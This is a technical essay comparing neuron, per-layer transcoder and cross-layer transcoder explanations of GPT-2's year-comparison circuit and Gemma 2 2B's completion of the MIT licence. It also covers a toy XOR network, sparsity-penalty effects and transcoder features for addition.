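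In an invented example, the start year is either 20 or 30, and there are three possible answers. Neuron A has activation 2 for both start years, and each unit of its activation changes the three logits by −1, 1 and 1. Neuron B is inactive when the start year is 20 and has activation 2 when it is 30. Each unit of its activation lowers the logit of 25 by 2 and doesn't change the other two.

| Start year | Part | Effect on 15 | Effect on 25 | Effect on 35 |
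|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | A | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | B | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 20 | A + B | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | A + B | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Neuron A's two rows are identical, which would appear as vertical stripes in a full heatmap. Its outputs are all correct for start year 20, but one is wrong for 30 because it promotes 25. Neuron B suppresses only one year, and only for one start year. Their sum is correct on both prompts, and the point where it turns positive moves right as the start year rises. With a hundred years on each axis, this would make a blue triangle above the diagonal.

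No single part can produce that triangle, or "do greater-than" alone, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern. Every row of its heatmap is therefore a multiple of the same row. The differences within a row matter more than the colours, since adding 3 to every year's logit would turn a whole row blue without changing the years' probabilities relative to one another.

### The neurons

Hanna and colleagues looked most closely at MLP 10. They patched each of its 3,072 neurons in turn and found that most had almost no effect on the score. Goodfire later summarised the result as neurons that suppress years before the start year and promote years after it, which is true of the neurons as a group. As the formula requires, no single neuron does the comparison. Summing the ten most important neurons gives a rough version of the triangle, and summing the top 100 or 200 gives a much sharper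 one.

The heatmaps vary a good deal between neurons. Like neuron A above, the fourth most important neuron promotes late years whatever the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for other start years. The tenth suppresses all the candidate years when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century, where few correct answers remain.

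The neuron account is also unfinished, because Hanna and colleagues couldn't say conclusively how the MLPs compare the years. When they plotted the inputs to the MLPs in two dimensions, the start years lay in order around a curve, which suggested that the model might compare positions on it. But removing those dimensions hardly changed the score, and erasing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output only lowered it from 81.7% to 64.7%. They left open the possibility that the model has memorised which years follow which, as in a lookup table.

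### Per-layer transcoder features

Dunefsky and colleagues began with a single prompt. The most important paths ran through features of the layer-10 transcoder, and these features received their input through head 1 of layer 9. Hanna and colleagues had already found the same head and the layer-10 MLP.

Next, they ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked out the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. To learn what each feature responds to, they traced its connections back through the same attention head to features in the first layer, and from there to the tokens that would activate those features most. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens, even though they make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Because this calculation uses only weights, it is stronger evidence than finding that a feature is active on the right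 prompts.

The three features with the highest variance each respond most strongly to a certain range of start years for the war. They promote the years after that range and suppress the years before it. The circuit is therefore simpler to describe in words with these features than with neurons.

Dunefsky and colleagues also measured how many parts this account needs. They ranked the layer-10 features by variance, kept the top $k$, set the others to zero, and computed the probability difference. They did the same with the neurons of MLP 10, for every $k$ up to 100. The transcoder features did better when $k$ was below 24. A handful of them recovered most of the original model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. But the transcoder never recovered the full performance.

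The transcoder's score dropped sharply at the 24th feature. This feature promotes all years about equally, which Dunefsky and colleagues suggest might explain the drop. That can't be the whole explanation, because their score compares only the two-digit years with one another, so an exactly equal boost to all of them would cancel out. The drop could come from the small differences that remain, from the feature's effect on layer 11, or from the final normalisation, which shrinks every other contribution when one vector is large. Removing the feature restored the curve, but removing a part after seeing that it lowers the score fits the circuit to the test.

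This experiment may also understate how well the neurons perform. Ranking by variance puts a steadily active neuron near the bottom even if it contributes a lot, and the fourth most important neuron in Hanna and colleagues' ranking changes little between start years. Ranking neurons and features by their measured effect on the score would be fairer, and would probably have placed the harmful feature last.

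### Goodfire's cross-layer features

Goodfire trained a CLT on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 features in each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. Its L0 was 79 and its token accuracy was 59%, which the team considered consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' results. They built one attribution graph, for the prompt about the war that began in 1711. Many of the graph's features were at the token "11" and fed into others at the final position, mostly in the later layers. The team didn't group features into supernodes.

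To choose features for study, they took the ten most likely output tokens and, for each one, the 16 features with the strongest direct edges to it. This gave 160 candidates before they removed duplicates. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years to draw a heatmap for each candidate. Since a CLT feature writes to several layers, they first added up its decoder vectors:

$$v_f(YY)=a_f(YY)\sum_{\ell'\ge \ell}W_{\text{dec},f}^{\ell\to\ell'}$$

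Finally, they selected by hand the features that had clear or interesting interpretations.

| Feature | Start years on which it contributes | Effect on predicted years |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all, with little variation | promotes those above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | promotes about 10 to 30, suppresses later ones |
| 349410 | 11 | promotes those around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | promotes the same low range, suppresses higher ones |
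| 399423 | odd years | promotes even years, suppresses odd ones |
| 475549 | mainly some that end in 1 | promotes those that end in 2 |

Feature 425104, in layer 8, had the strongest edge to the answer "18". Its heatmap makes it look like a poor comparison feature, because it would promote 62 even after a start year of 90. But the texts that activate it most contain sequences of dates, and the feature is active at the larger dates, including one in Roman numerals. The team found this contrast puzzling and suggested that a heatmap may miss how features interact because it isolates one feature.

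The flat heatmap and the example texts may conflict less than they seem to, because a feature that represents "a later date comes next" would fit both. Every prompt behind the heatmap should be followed by a later date, so the feature would be about equally active on all of them. It would promote high numbers in general because they are more often the later ones. Other features would then have to supply the start year, as neuron B does in the invented example.

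Feature 461858 could be one of them. It contributes only when the start year is between 6 and 14, and in its example texts it is active before larger numbers in a sequence. Since the team had selected features on a prompt with the year 11, they suggested that many similar features cover other ranges. Feature 349410 is even narrower and looks like an entry in a lookup table. However, it is active more broadly in its example texts, before many kinds of number under 30.

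The parity feature, 399423, is the strangest. It had the sixth strongest edge, out of 146, to the answer "20". Outside this task it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Goodfire read it as an abstract feature for opposites that the model also applies to odd and even numbers. A heatmap and a set of example texts are little evidence for such a large claim. The team didn't report ablating or steering the feature, so the label "opposites" remains a guess, and the edge to "20" only shows what the feature does in the replacement model. Another feature promotes multiples of 5, which people may write more often.

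Goodfire concluded that the CLT had found relevant structure without the laborious experiments the neuron study needed, but that its results were less clean. Some leading features depended less on the start year than the neurons did, others were active over a much narrower range of years, and the features for parity and final digits had no clear counterpart among the neurons.

### Differences that the design could produce

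The three groups used different rules for choosing parts as well as different decompositions, and these rules would pick out different parts even from the same dictionary. Suppose that three parts have the same activation $a$ and are equally helpful whenever they are active. The first is active on every prompt, the second on half of the start years, including 11 but not 01, and the third only on 11.

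| Selection rule | Active on every prompt | Active on half | Active on 11 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues: average loss when patched from an 01 prompt | none | large | very small |
| Dunefsky and colleagues: variance over 100 prompts | 0 | $0.25a^2$ | $0.01a^2$ |
| Goodfire: direct edge on the 1711 prompt | full | full | full |

Each part's variance is $a^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of prompts on which the part is active. Path patching misses the first part because its activation is the same on the 01 prompt, so swapping in that activation changes nothing. The fourth neuron's steady pattern must weaken on the 01 prompts, or path patching would have missed it too. Only Goodfire's rule would rank all three parts equally.

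The design could therefore explain both contrasts in how strongly features depend on the start year. A feature like 425104, which has nearly the same activation for every start year, can rank first on one prompt but would score close to zero under either of the other rules. A feature like 349410 would barely show up in an average over start years. Feature 461858 is less extreme. It is active for nine of the 100 years, so its variance would be about $0.08a^2$, a third of the variance of a feature active for half of them. Goodfire's team noted that combining scores from many prompts might remove some distracting features and give a circuit more like the earlier one.

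The choice of score could explain the parity feature. Probability difference only distinguishes years later than the start year from other years. If a neuron moves five percentage points of probability from 21 to 20 after a start year of 11, the score stays the same because both answers are valid. Hanna and colleagues therefore could not have found a neuron that did only this, however strong its effect. Goodfire instead ranked features by their edges to particular answers, including 18 and 20. This ranking can pick up more kinds of feature, including a preference for even numbers, which helps explain why the model predicts 20 rather than 21.

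Something similar applies to feature 402486, which raises the years up to about 26 and lowers the rest. For a war that began in 1711, this is close to what GPT-2 does, since the model's probabilities fall off after 15 to 20 years. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 11 also mainly promotes about the first 50 years after the start. Goodfire described the feature's preference for small numbers as seemingly wrong for the task, but it only seems wrong if the behaviour to be explained is "greater than" in the strict sense.

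A CLT feature's heatmap uses the sum of its decoder vectors, so it differs in kind from a neuron's. A neuron in MLP 10 writes only to that layer's output, while a CLT feature in layer 8 may write to layers 8, 9, 10 and 11. The feature's heatmap then combines effects that the neuron account divides among four MLPs. Summing correctly gives the feature's total direct effect on the output, but it hides any cancellation between layers. The CLT may also have turned indirect effects into direct ones, as CLTs did in the toy model of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. Most of MLP 8's effect in GPT-2 passes through the later MLPs, but a CLT can represent some of it as a layer-8 feature writing directly to the later MLPs' outputs. It is unknown whether this happened here. Splitting each heatmap by the layer written to would be a simple first check.

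Selecting features by hand can establish that a parity feature exists in this CLT, but not what share of the circuit such features make up. Goodfire's comparison also begins with heatmaps of three neurons that the team said show "clear greater-than behavior". Hanna and colleagues had said that no individual neuron computes greater-than, and some neurons further down their ranking are as insensitive to the start year, or as limited in range, as several of the CLT features. Including those neurons weakens the contrast between neurons and CLT features.

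Some of the narrowness probably comes from the decomposition, and Lindsey and colleagues think sparse training likely produces it. If the model represents years in order along a curve, a sparse dictionary can cut the curve into short stretches and give each its own feature, because training rewards the dictionary for preserving information, not the curve's shape. Lindsey and colleagues also call a graph for one prompt an "execution trace". The graph here records how the model handled 1711, and a researcher would need graphs for many start years to see a general method. Still, Hanna and colleagues could not show that GPT-2 relies on the ordered curve, which is a reason not to assume that the features have broken up something the model uses.

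The comparison between the two kinds of transcoder is even less reliable. Dunefsky and colleagues' features cover wider ranges of years than feature 461858, but their rule for selecting features favours wide ranges. Their dictionary also had half as many features per layer, and they trained it on different text.

Researchers could settle most of this with existing dictionaries. They could rank the neurons by their direct effect on the answers to the 1711 prompt, and rank the CLT features by patching them from 01 prompts and averaging over start years. If flat and narrow parts also appear among the neurons when ranked by direct effect, they result from the study design. If the CLT features remain much narrower when ranked by patching, the decomposition accounts for the difference. None of the three studies includes this exchange of methods.

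### Using an earlier circuit as the standard

Goodfire chose this task because it has a "well-characterized circuit", which makes it a natural test for a new tool. Whether the earlier circuit can serve as ground truth depends on the part. The finding that certain heads carry the start year to MLPs 8 to 11 doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the MLPs, and Hanna and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. A transcoder graph that showed the start year taking another route would therefore be suspect. Dunefsky and colleagues' circuit agrees with the finding, at least for head 1 of layer 9 and MLP 10. Goodfire's graph is also broadly consistent with it, but the team's closer analysis covered only features at the final position, so it provides little evidence about the route.

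The earlier account is a much weaker standard inside the MLPs because it depends on one decomposition, one score and one choice of altered prompt. Judging a CLT by its resemblance to the neurons would count the parity feature as an error, even though the neuron study could not detect parity. It would also favor any decomposition whose parts look like neurons, although transcoders were trained because neurons seemed to be the wrong parts.

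One advantage of neurons is that their contributions add up to exactly each MLP's output, so any explanation that contradicts that sum is wrong. But the sum alone doesn't identify which neurons work together. If the neuron and CLT accounts disagree, a researcher therefore can't tell from that alone whether the CLT distorted the mechanism or the neuron study missed part of it. Both accounts could also be correct at different levels of detail.

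Toy models avoid the problem because the researchers who build them know the circuit beforehand, but a language model may not behave like a toy. For GPT-2, the more useful part of the earlier study is its list of successes and failures on related prompts. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model wrongly predicts later years, and Hanna and colleagues traced the mistake to the same heads and MLPs that it uses on the original prompt. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", it repeats YY, using a different set of heads and MLPs. A good decomposition should therefore show much the same year features in the first case as on the original prompt, and much less of them in the second. If a CLT needed entirely new features to explain the first mistake, that would suggest that its dictionary had split up a single mechanism in GPT-2.

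## A memorised software licence: two transcoders, two explanations

Goodfire could compare its CLT with an earlier account of how GPT-2 handles years, but Georg Lange and colleagues had no such account for the behaviour they studied in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They examined how Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer open model from Google, completes the MIT licence, a short text found in a huge number of software projects. The licence lets people "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" the software, and after "and/or" the model predicts " sell" with a probability close to 100%. The team traced this prediction with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and with a CLT. One of the resulting graphs suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of English grammar, and the other suggests that it recites the licence from memory.

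### Two graphs for one word

In the PLT graph, two groups of late-layer features at the token " or" matter most. One group promotes any form of "sell", including " sold", " selling" and " sale". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form, such as " sell", " edit", " build" and " bake". Suppose, for illustration, that the first group adds 5 to the logit of every form of "sell" and the second adds 4 to the logit of every present-tense verb. Then " sell" gets 9, " selling" gets 5 and " edit" gets 4. If these three were the only candidates, " sell" would have a probability of about 98%, although both groups also promote other words.

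The verb-form group gets its input from the verbs earlier in the list and from features for software and legal text. The "sell" group gets its input from a larger circuit that recognises the "and/or" construction and, separately, the context of a software licence. It also has some direct edges from tokens typical of the MIT licence, and these edges may supply the memorised word. On this account, the grammar circuits work as they would on any other text, and a few memorised features correct their output.

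The CLT graph also contains a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these two features get most of their input from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active on almost everything. The team found no counterpart to the present-tense-verb features. Someone with only this graph would conclude that the model goes almost directly from the licence's tokens to the next word.

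To test whether the disputed features had a role outside the licence, the team had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of the 20 matching prompts and in none of the controls. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 32% to 77% on matching text and as high as 14% on controls. The features are clearly selective, but "present-tense verbs in a list" is too broad a label, since they were inactive on nine lists that fit it.

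The team also steered two of these features, one in layer 22 and one in layer 25. At a modest strength of −0.7, the model predicted " selling" instead of " sell" on the real licence. If the PLT account is right, this happens because steering reverses the verb-form group's contribution. With the invented numbers, that contribution goes from 4 to −2.8, so " sell" falls to 2.2, below " selling" at 5. The team then made up a licence that also had a list of present-tense verbs. The same features were active on it, and steering them moved the predictions towards " publishing", " printing" and " licensing".

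These tests are good evidence that the features aren't specific to the MIT licence, but weaker evidence that Gemma computes verb form as a separate step. Layer 25 is the model's last, so a feature there can only affect the output directly, and steering against a vector that promotes present-tense verbs is almost bound to make those verbs less likely. The 40 prompts avoid this problem because they involve no intervention, but they only show that a transcoder can recognise such lists from information in the residual stream, not that Gemma's own MLPs use that information.

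Still, the features' generality matters to the dispute. If they had been active only on the MIT licence, the CLT could reasonably have absorbed them into an earlier feature for the licence. Lange and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable for features that are active, and can be steered, on text the model has never memorised.

### A network with a known circuit

To explain why a CLT might drop such a step, the team set the weights of a very small network by hand. It has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. Its four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

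$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=1$, both XORs are true. In the first layer, $e=\text{ReLU}(1+1-1)=1$ and $h=\text{ReLU}(1+1-1)=1$, while $f$ and $g$ are both $\text{ReLU}(-3)=0$. The second layer adds these up and gets $i=\text{ReLU}(2-1)=1$, so the answer is true. If $d$ were −1, $c$ and $d$ would agree, so $h$ would be 0 and $i$ would be $\text{ReLU}(1-1)=0$. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

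A CLT can reproduce all of this with features that read only the original inputs. For the input above, one layer-0 feature can have encoder weights 1, −1, −1 and 1. Its weighted sum is 4 on this input and at most 2 on the other fifteen, so a threshold of 3 makes it active on this input alone. With decoder weights of 0.25, it writes $e=1$ and $h=1$ to the first layer's output and, through its second decoder, $i=1$ to the second layer's output. All the values are correct, but in the resulting graph $i$ comes directly from the inputs and has no connection to $e$ or $h$.

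At least one XOR is true on twelve of the inputs, and a feature like this for each of them would reproduce the whole network with nothing active in layer 1. This lookup table is also sparser than the true circuit, with an average L0 of 0.75 compared with 1.25 for five features that copy the five neurons. Three of those five features would be active on each of the four inputs where the answer is true, and one on each of the eight where a single XOR is true.

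The CLT trained on all 16 inputs learned a more compact table. It had 32 features in each layer but used only eight, all in layer 0. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the values that would otherwise be wrong. On average, about two features were active per input, and the reconstruction was perfect.

A PLT also reconstructed the network perfectly, but it kept the second step, and its layer-1 encoder reads only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. A PLT can't skip layer 1, because it can only produce $i$ with a feature in that layer. In principle, it could still have read $i$ from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which remain in the residual stream at that point, so the architecture makes the right answer easier to find but doesn't guarantee it.

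An intervention shows which circuit is right. If a researcher sets $e$ through $h$ to zero just before layer 1 reads them, $i$ becomes 0 on every input in the original network. According to the CLT's circuit, $i$ doesn't depend on those values, so it should stay at 1 in the example above. The same test can distinguish a real sequence of steps from *cross-layer superposition*, in which several layers act like one large MLP and each adds to the same feature. CLTs were designed for cross-layer superposition, where cutting the connection between the layers should leave the behaviour largely intact.

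*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, gives a reason to expect transcoders to stay close to the original mechanism. Each transcoder has to predict the true result of one step. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another program's memory after every step would probably have to use the same algorithm. This argument is less reassuring for CLTs. The XOR lookup table matches the network's state after each of the two layers but still gets the mechanism wrong, because it doesn't compute the second state from the first.

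### The price of an extra decoder

The toy result matters mainly because training can also favour the lookup table in larger models, which Lange and colleagues attribute to the sparsity penalty. Under the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature with activation $a$ adds $\lambda\tanh(c\,\|W\|\,a)$ to the loss, where $W$ is all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated.

Suppose that a feature writes to $N$ layers with decoder vectors of equal norm $r$. The squared norm of the joined vector is the sum of the squared norms of its pieces, so

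$$\|W\|=\sqrt{r^2+r^2+\cdots+r^2}=r\sqrt{N}$$

When $z$ is small, $\tanh z\approx z$, and the penalty on the feature is about $\lambda c a r\sqrt{N}$. If $N$ separate features with the same activation each write to one layer, each has a penalty of about $\lambda c a r$, for a total of $\lambda c a r N$. The penalty for writing to 16 layers is therefore four times the penalty for writing to one if a single feature does it, and sixteen times if 16 separate features do.

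The gap widens for large activations because tanh levels off at 1. Once a feature's penalty is near the maximum, adding decoders increases it very little. The table gives penalties in units of $\lambda$.

| Value of $car$ | One feature, one layer | One feature, 16 layers | 16 features, one layer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 15.4 |

In the XOR example, the lookup feature writes three values of 1, so its penalty in the small-value range is $\sqrt3\approx1.7$, compared with 3 for the separate features $e$, $h$ and $i$. Two of those values are in the same layer, so a small part of the reduction doesn't come from cross-layer decoders. A PLT could also reduce the penalty somewhat by merging $e$ and $h$ into one feature.

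One objection to this argument is that a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing. If the toy network had 20 pairs of inputs instead of two, copying its neurons would take 41 features, whereas a lookup table would need over a million for the true cases alone. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger settings. But the penalty applies to active features, not to the size of the dictionary, so training can favour using a CLT's spare features for shortcuts. Shortcuts need the fewest extra features for text that recurs word for word, such as a licence.

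### Signs of the bias in language models

If the argument holds for language models, CLT features should be concentrated in early layers. The team first tested this in GPT-2 Small, training both kinds of transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text with 10,000 features per layer and an L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. Researchers usually train a PLT's layers separately, but the team trained them together on a summed loss, as for a CLT, so that joint training couldn't explain any difference. The PLT's L0 was similar in every layer, while the CLT's was highest in layer 0, often more than three times that of later layers.

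The second check used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. For each graph, the team computed how much of the positive edge weight came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n)=\frac{\sum_{\ell\le n}\sum_{e\in E_\ell}w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e\in E_\ell}w_e}$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges that start at features in layer $\ell$. With PLTs, $C(n)$ rose roughly linearly, so every layer contributed about equally. With the CLT, $C(n)$ jumped at layer 1, and nearly all the weight came from layers 0 and 1.

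It is unclear how many prompts this result is based on. The method description gives 60, split equally between memorised sequences, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet, but the caption of the plotted curves gives 45. For the published result, 45 is the safer figure because the caption describes the curves, and 60 may be the number the team started with.

Either way, a concentration in early layers doesn't show that the CLT skipped real steps. Collapsing harmless repetition, as in most of Anthropic's Copenhagen chain, would shift L0 and edge weight towards early layers just as a harmful shortcut would. An edge from a layer-0 feature also includes the feature's writes to later layers, so $C(n)$ measures where features read, not where their effects occur. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that really persists across ten layers can look identical to a shortcut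 past them.

Later results from a larger model are also less extreme. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer open model from Alibaba. Their method keeps exactly 360 features active for each token, in any layers, so the average is 10 per layer. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would seem to require, and the last layer received 0.90. Zhuo and colleagues link both results to the fact that a feature can have extra decoders without using more of the 360. But layer 16, in the middle of the model, received the most, at 14.36. A CLT with the usual JumpReLU activation peaked in the same layer, although its allocation varied much more, from 1.35 to 28.49. Middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct, and this evidently mattered more than the advantage of reading early.

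### Is the CLT at fault?

One reader of Lange's results objected that the licence case shows only that this CLT missed a middle-layer feature. Lange replied that this is exactly the claim, along with a reason to expect such misses often. The reason is sound, but a general incentive doesn't explain every missing feature. A dictionary can also lack a feature because it was trained on too few examples or has too few features. Lange said the team was working on more cases, and the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still calls the language-model evidence "preliminary".

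A related complaint was that a single layer could compute the XOR function perfectly well, so a one-layer CLT might count as faithful. Lange's answer was that a CLT should show how the original network gets its answer, and the original takes two steps. (Another reader suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1, which leads to the dispute over whether faithfulness is anything more than predicting behaviour on new inputs.)

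It is also possible that Gemma really does look up " sell" from the licence's tokens, and that the intermediate structure exists only in the PLT. Lange and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Olah gives an example of a single-layer transcoder learning a feature that the original model didn't have. The original model computes the absolute value of each entry of its input separately. He made one input, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere, recur in 5% of the transcoder's training data. The transcoder learned a feature that was active on that input and reproduced the whole answer at once, because the sparsity penalty rewarded it for handling a common input with fewer active parts.

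This example shows that the objection is possible in principle, but it doesn't support the objection in the licence case. Repetition made Olah's transcoder show *memorisation* that wasn't in the model, whereas the disputed PLT features are general and active on lists the transcoder can't have seen many times. The suspect parts of the PLT graph are instead the direct edges from licence tokens to the "sell" group. The training text for both dictionaries probably included the MIT licence many times, so some of the memorisation in either graph could belong to the transcoders and not to Gemma. In the CLT's case, this could add to the effect of lightly penalised decoders. Lange also mentioned that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which the team couldn't explain. This is odd if the model handles such sequences by simple lookup, which should be the easiest kind of computation for a CLT to represent.

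The most serious weakness is that different groups trained the two dictionaries for Gemma. The PLTs came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, while Hanna and Piotrowski trained the CLT. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* lists about 98,000 features for the CLT's first layer, so a shortage of features isn't an obvious explanation for the missing verb group, but differences in training text, sparsity or length of training could explain it. The GPT-2 experiment controlled for these differences, but it only compared L0 by layer and included no case like the licence.

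In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained a better-matched pair, with both kinds of transcoder on the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. On an acronym prompt, they confirmed that a CLT graph needs fewer nodes than a PLT graph to account for the same share of influence, but they did not test whether the nodes missing from the CLT graph were real steps. Someone could repeat the licence case with these transcoders if the smaller models have also memorised the text.

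However, how the CLTs were initialised could bias such a test. To save compute, McDougall and colleagues started them from single-layer features, chosen from the earliest layers onwards. To avoid duplicates, after choosing each feature they excluded the later features whose encoders had the largest dot products with its decoder. The same dot product measures how strongly one transcoder feature drives another, so a feature that computes something new from an earlier one may look like a copy of it. If "Paris" strongly activates "France", this rule could remove "France" at the start. Training could bring it back, but in a related dictionary initialised similarly, the decoders stayed fairly close to their initial values.

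Interventions on the CLT's own features may not resolve the question either. Lange and colleagues had expected steering with CLT features to be easier than it was, because one feature is supposed to represent a whole chain. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most CLT features in Gemma 2 2B had no measurable effect when ablated one at a time. On average, only about 185 did, and about 255 did in Llama 3.2 1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the features. If ablating an early licence feature left " sell" unchanged, it could therefore mean that the lookup isn't real or that other features had compensated.

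Intervening on Gemma between the early layers and layer 22 would be more informative than steering in layer 25, because it would test a step that the two graphs disagree about. A researcher could take the activations at " or" from a list of participles ("publishing, distributing, and/or") and transfer only the part that encodes verb form into those layers of the licence run. If the PLT account is right, the late verb-form features should weaken and the prediction should move towards " selling". If the CLT account is right, the transfer should make little difference, because the early layers have already determined the word.

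### Attempts to remove the bias

Lange and colleagues had not tested any remedies when they published, but they thought the most promising was to change the norm in the penalty. If the penalty adds up the norms of a feature's decoders instead of taking the norm of all the decoders joined into one vector, $N$ decoders of norm $r$ contribute $Nr$ instead of $r\sqrt N$. A reader who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how L0 was spread across layers and widened the range of decoder norms, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

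That report is informal, but the tanh offers a plausible explanation. In the second row of the earlier table, a summed norm would raise the input to the tanh from 8 to 32, and the cost would still be 1.00. To make 16 decoders as expensive as 16 features, the penalty would have to apply the tanh to each decoder separately and then add the results:

$$\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{N}\tanh(c\,\|w_k\|\,a)$$

With this version, a feature that writes to 16 layers would incur a penalty of 15.4. The full penalty would also apply to harmless repetition, which CLTs are designed to represent efficiently. No penalty on decoders alone can avoid this trade-off, because it doesn't distinguish between a later layer repeating a feature and computing a new one.

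Another proposal is to limit how far ahead a feature can write. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT needs 3,240 sets of decoders, one for each pair of a reading layer and a layer it can write to. A five-layer limit reduces this to about 400. Features could still skip steps within that range, but a layer-0 feature could no longer directly supply the output of layer 22. The team also considered rewarding features whose activations track the original neurons, and penalising uneven L0, though the penalty might force spurious features to activate in layers that do little.

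To make the transcoder match the MLP's computation, Olah proposed penalising differences between their Jacobians. The *Jacobian* of a layer is the table of how much each of its outputs changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. The penalty removed the false memorisation feature in his absolute-value example, and it should also discourage the XOR shortcut. On the input traced above, a small increase in $e$ raises $i$ by the same amount in the original network, so that entry of the second layer's Jacobian is 1. For the CLT it is 0, because no active layer-1 feature reads $e$. Olah tried the penalty only on small single-layer examples. He also warned against matching the Jacobian exactly, since superposition probably adds small entries to it that a good transcoder should ignore.

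*Cross-Layer TopK* is the most developed of the later methods, but Zhuo and colleagues designed it to solve a different problem, that of lowering reconstruction error and speeding up training. Their method drops the sparsity penalty, so it does not penalise extra decoders. It ranks features by activation times the norm of the joined decoder vector and keeps the top 360 active. If anything, this favours features that write to many layers, because at the same activation and per-layer decoder norm, a feature that writes to 16 layers scores four times as high as one that writes to a single layer.

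Their experiments give some idea of how much enforcing an even L0 would worsen a CLT. They compared a baseline CLT with exactly 10 active features in every layer to one that could distribute the same total of 360 freely across layers. The even CLT left 27.64% of the variance unexplained, versus 27.07% for the free one, and its average replacement score over 100 prompts was 0.577, versus 0.617. The free allocation improved the first 27 layers but worsened the last nine. The PLTs found Gemma's verb-form features in late layers, so a method that moves features away from those layers could make this kind of omission more common. The two graph scores that Zhuo and colleagues report can't be used to tell whether it did, because the XOR lookup table would score a perfect 1 on both even though it leaves out the network's entire second step.

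## Addition: lookup tables, linear transforms and neurons

A transcoder circuit for two-digit sums contains something like a memorised table of digit pairs, even though one rule covers every case of addition. A lookup is a more plausible account of how a model completes a licence word for word, since it can't do that without having stored something about the text. Other researchers have described addition with linear transformations, or with a few dozen neurons whose activations rise and fall like waves. They used different decompositions and often different models, so it is hard to tell whether the accounts disagree.

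### One sum through a transcoder graph

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. To label the CLT features, they ran all 10,000 prompts of this form with numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid of the first number against the second. A feature for one sum appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for one pair of final digits appears as dots spaced ten apart in both directions.

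The model computes 36 + 59 along several paths at once. Features for the final digits 6 and 9 activate a *lookup-table feature*, "_6 + _9", which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Features for the approximate sizes of 36 and 59 activate less precise lookup-table features, which lead to a feature for sums near 92. Late features for sums ending in 95 combine the two results, since 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

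Ameisen and colleagues tested this by steering, as in the basketball case. Suppressing the final-digit features of either number also suppressed the rest of the final-digit path but left the approximate size mostly intact. With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the final digit of 9 + 9. With "_9" suppressed, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a final digit of 2. They therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing "_6 + _9" itself spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

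This is good evidence that Haiku handles final digits and approximate size separately. It is weaker evidence for the lookup table, because steering a feature disturbs whatever the model does with that direction, whether the model uses it for one digit pair or as part of a more general calculation.

Ameisen and colleagues explain the table by what a single feature can compute. A feature's input before its threshold is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, $p(x,y)=\alpha(x)+\beta(y)+c$, and therefore

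$$p(x,y)+p(z,w)=p(x,w)+p(z,y)$$

If both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. A feature for "the sum is 5" that is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A CLT can't compute a clean sum feature from two numbers in one step, so it needs intermediate features for narrower combinations. Likewise, a lookup table feature active on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also be active on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. A clean table therefore needs a separate feature for each ordered pair, which means 100 features for the final digits alone.

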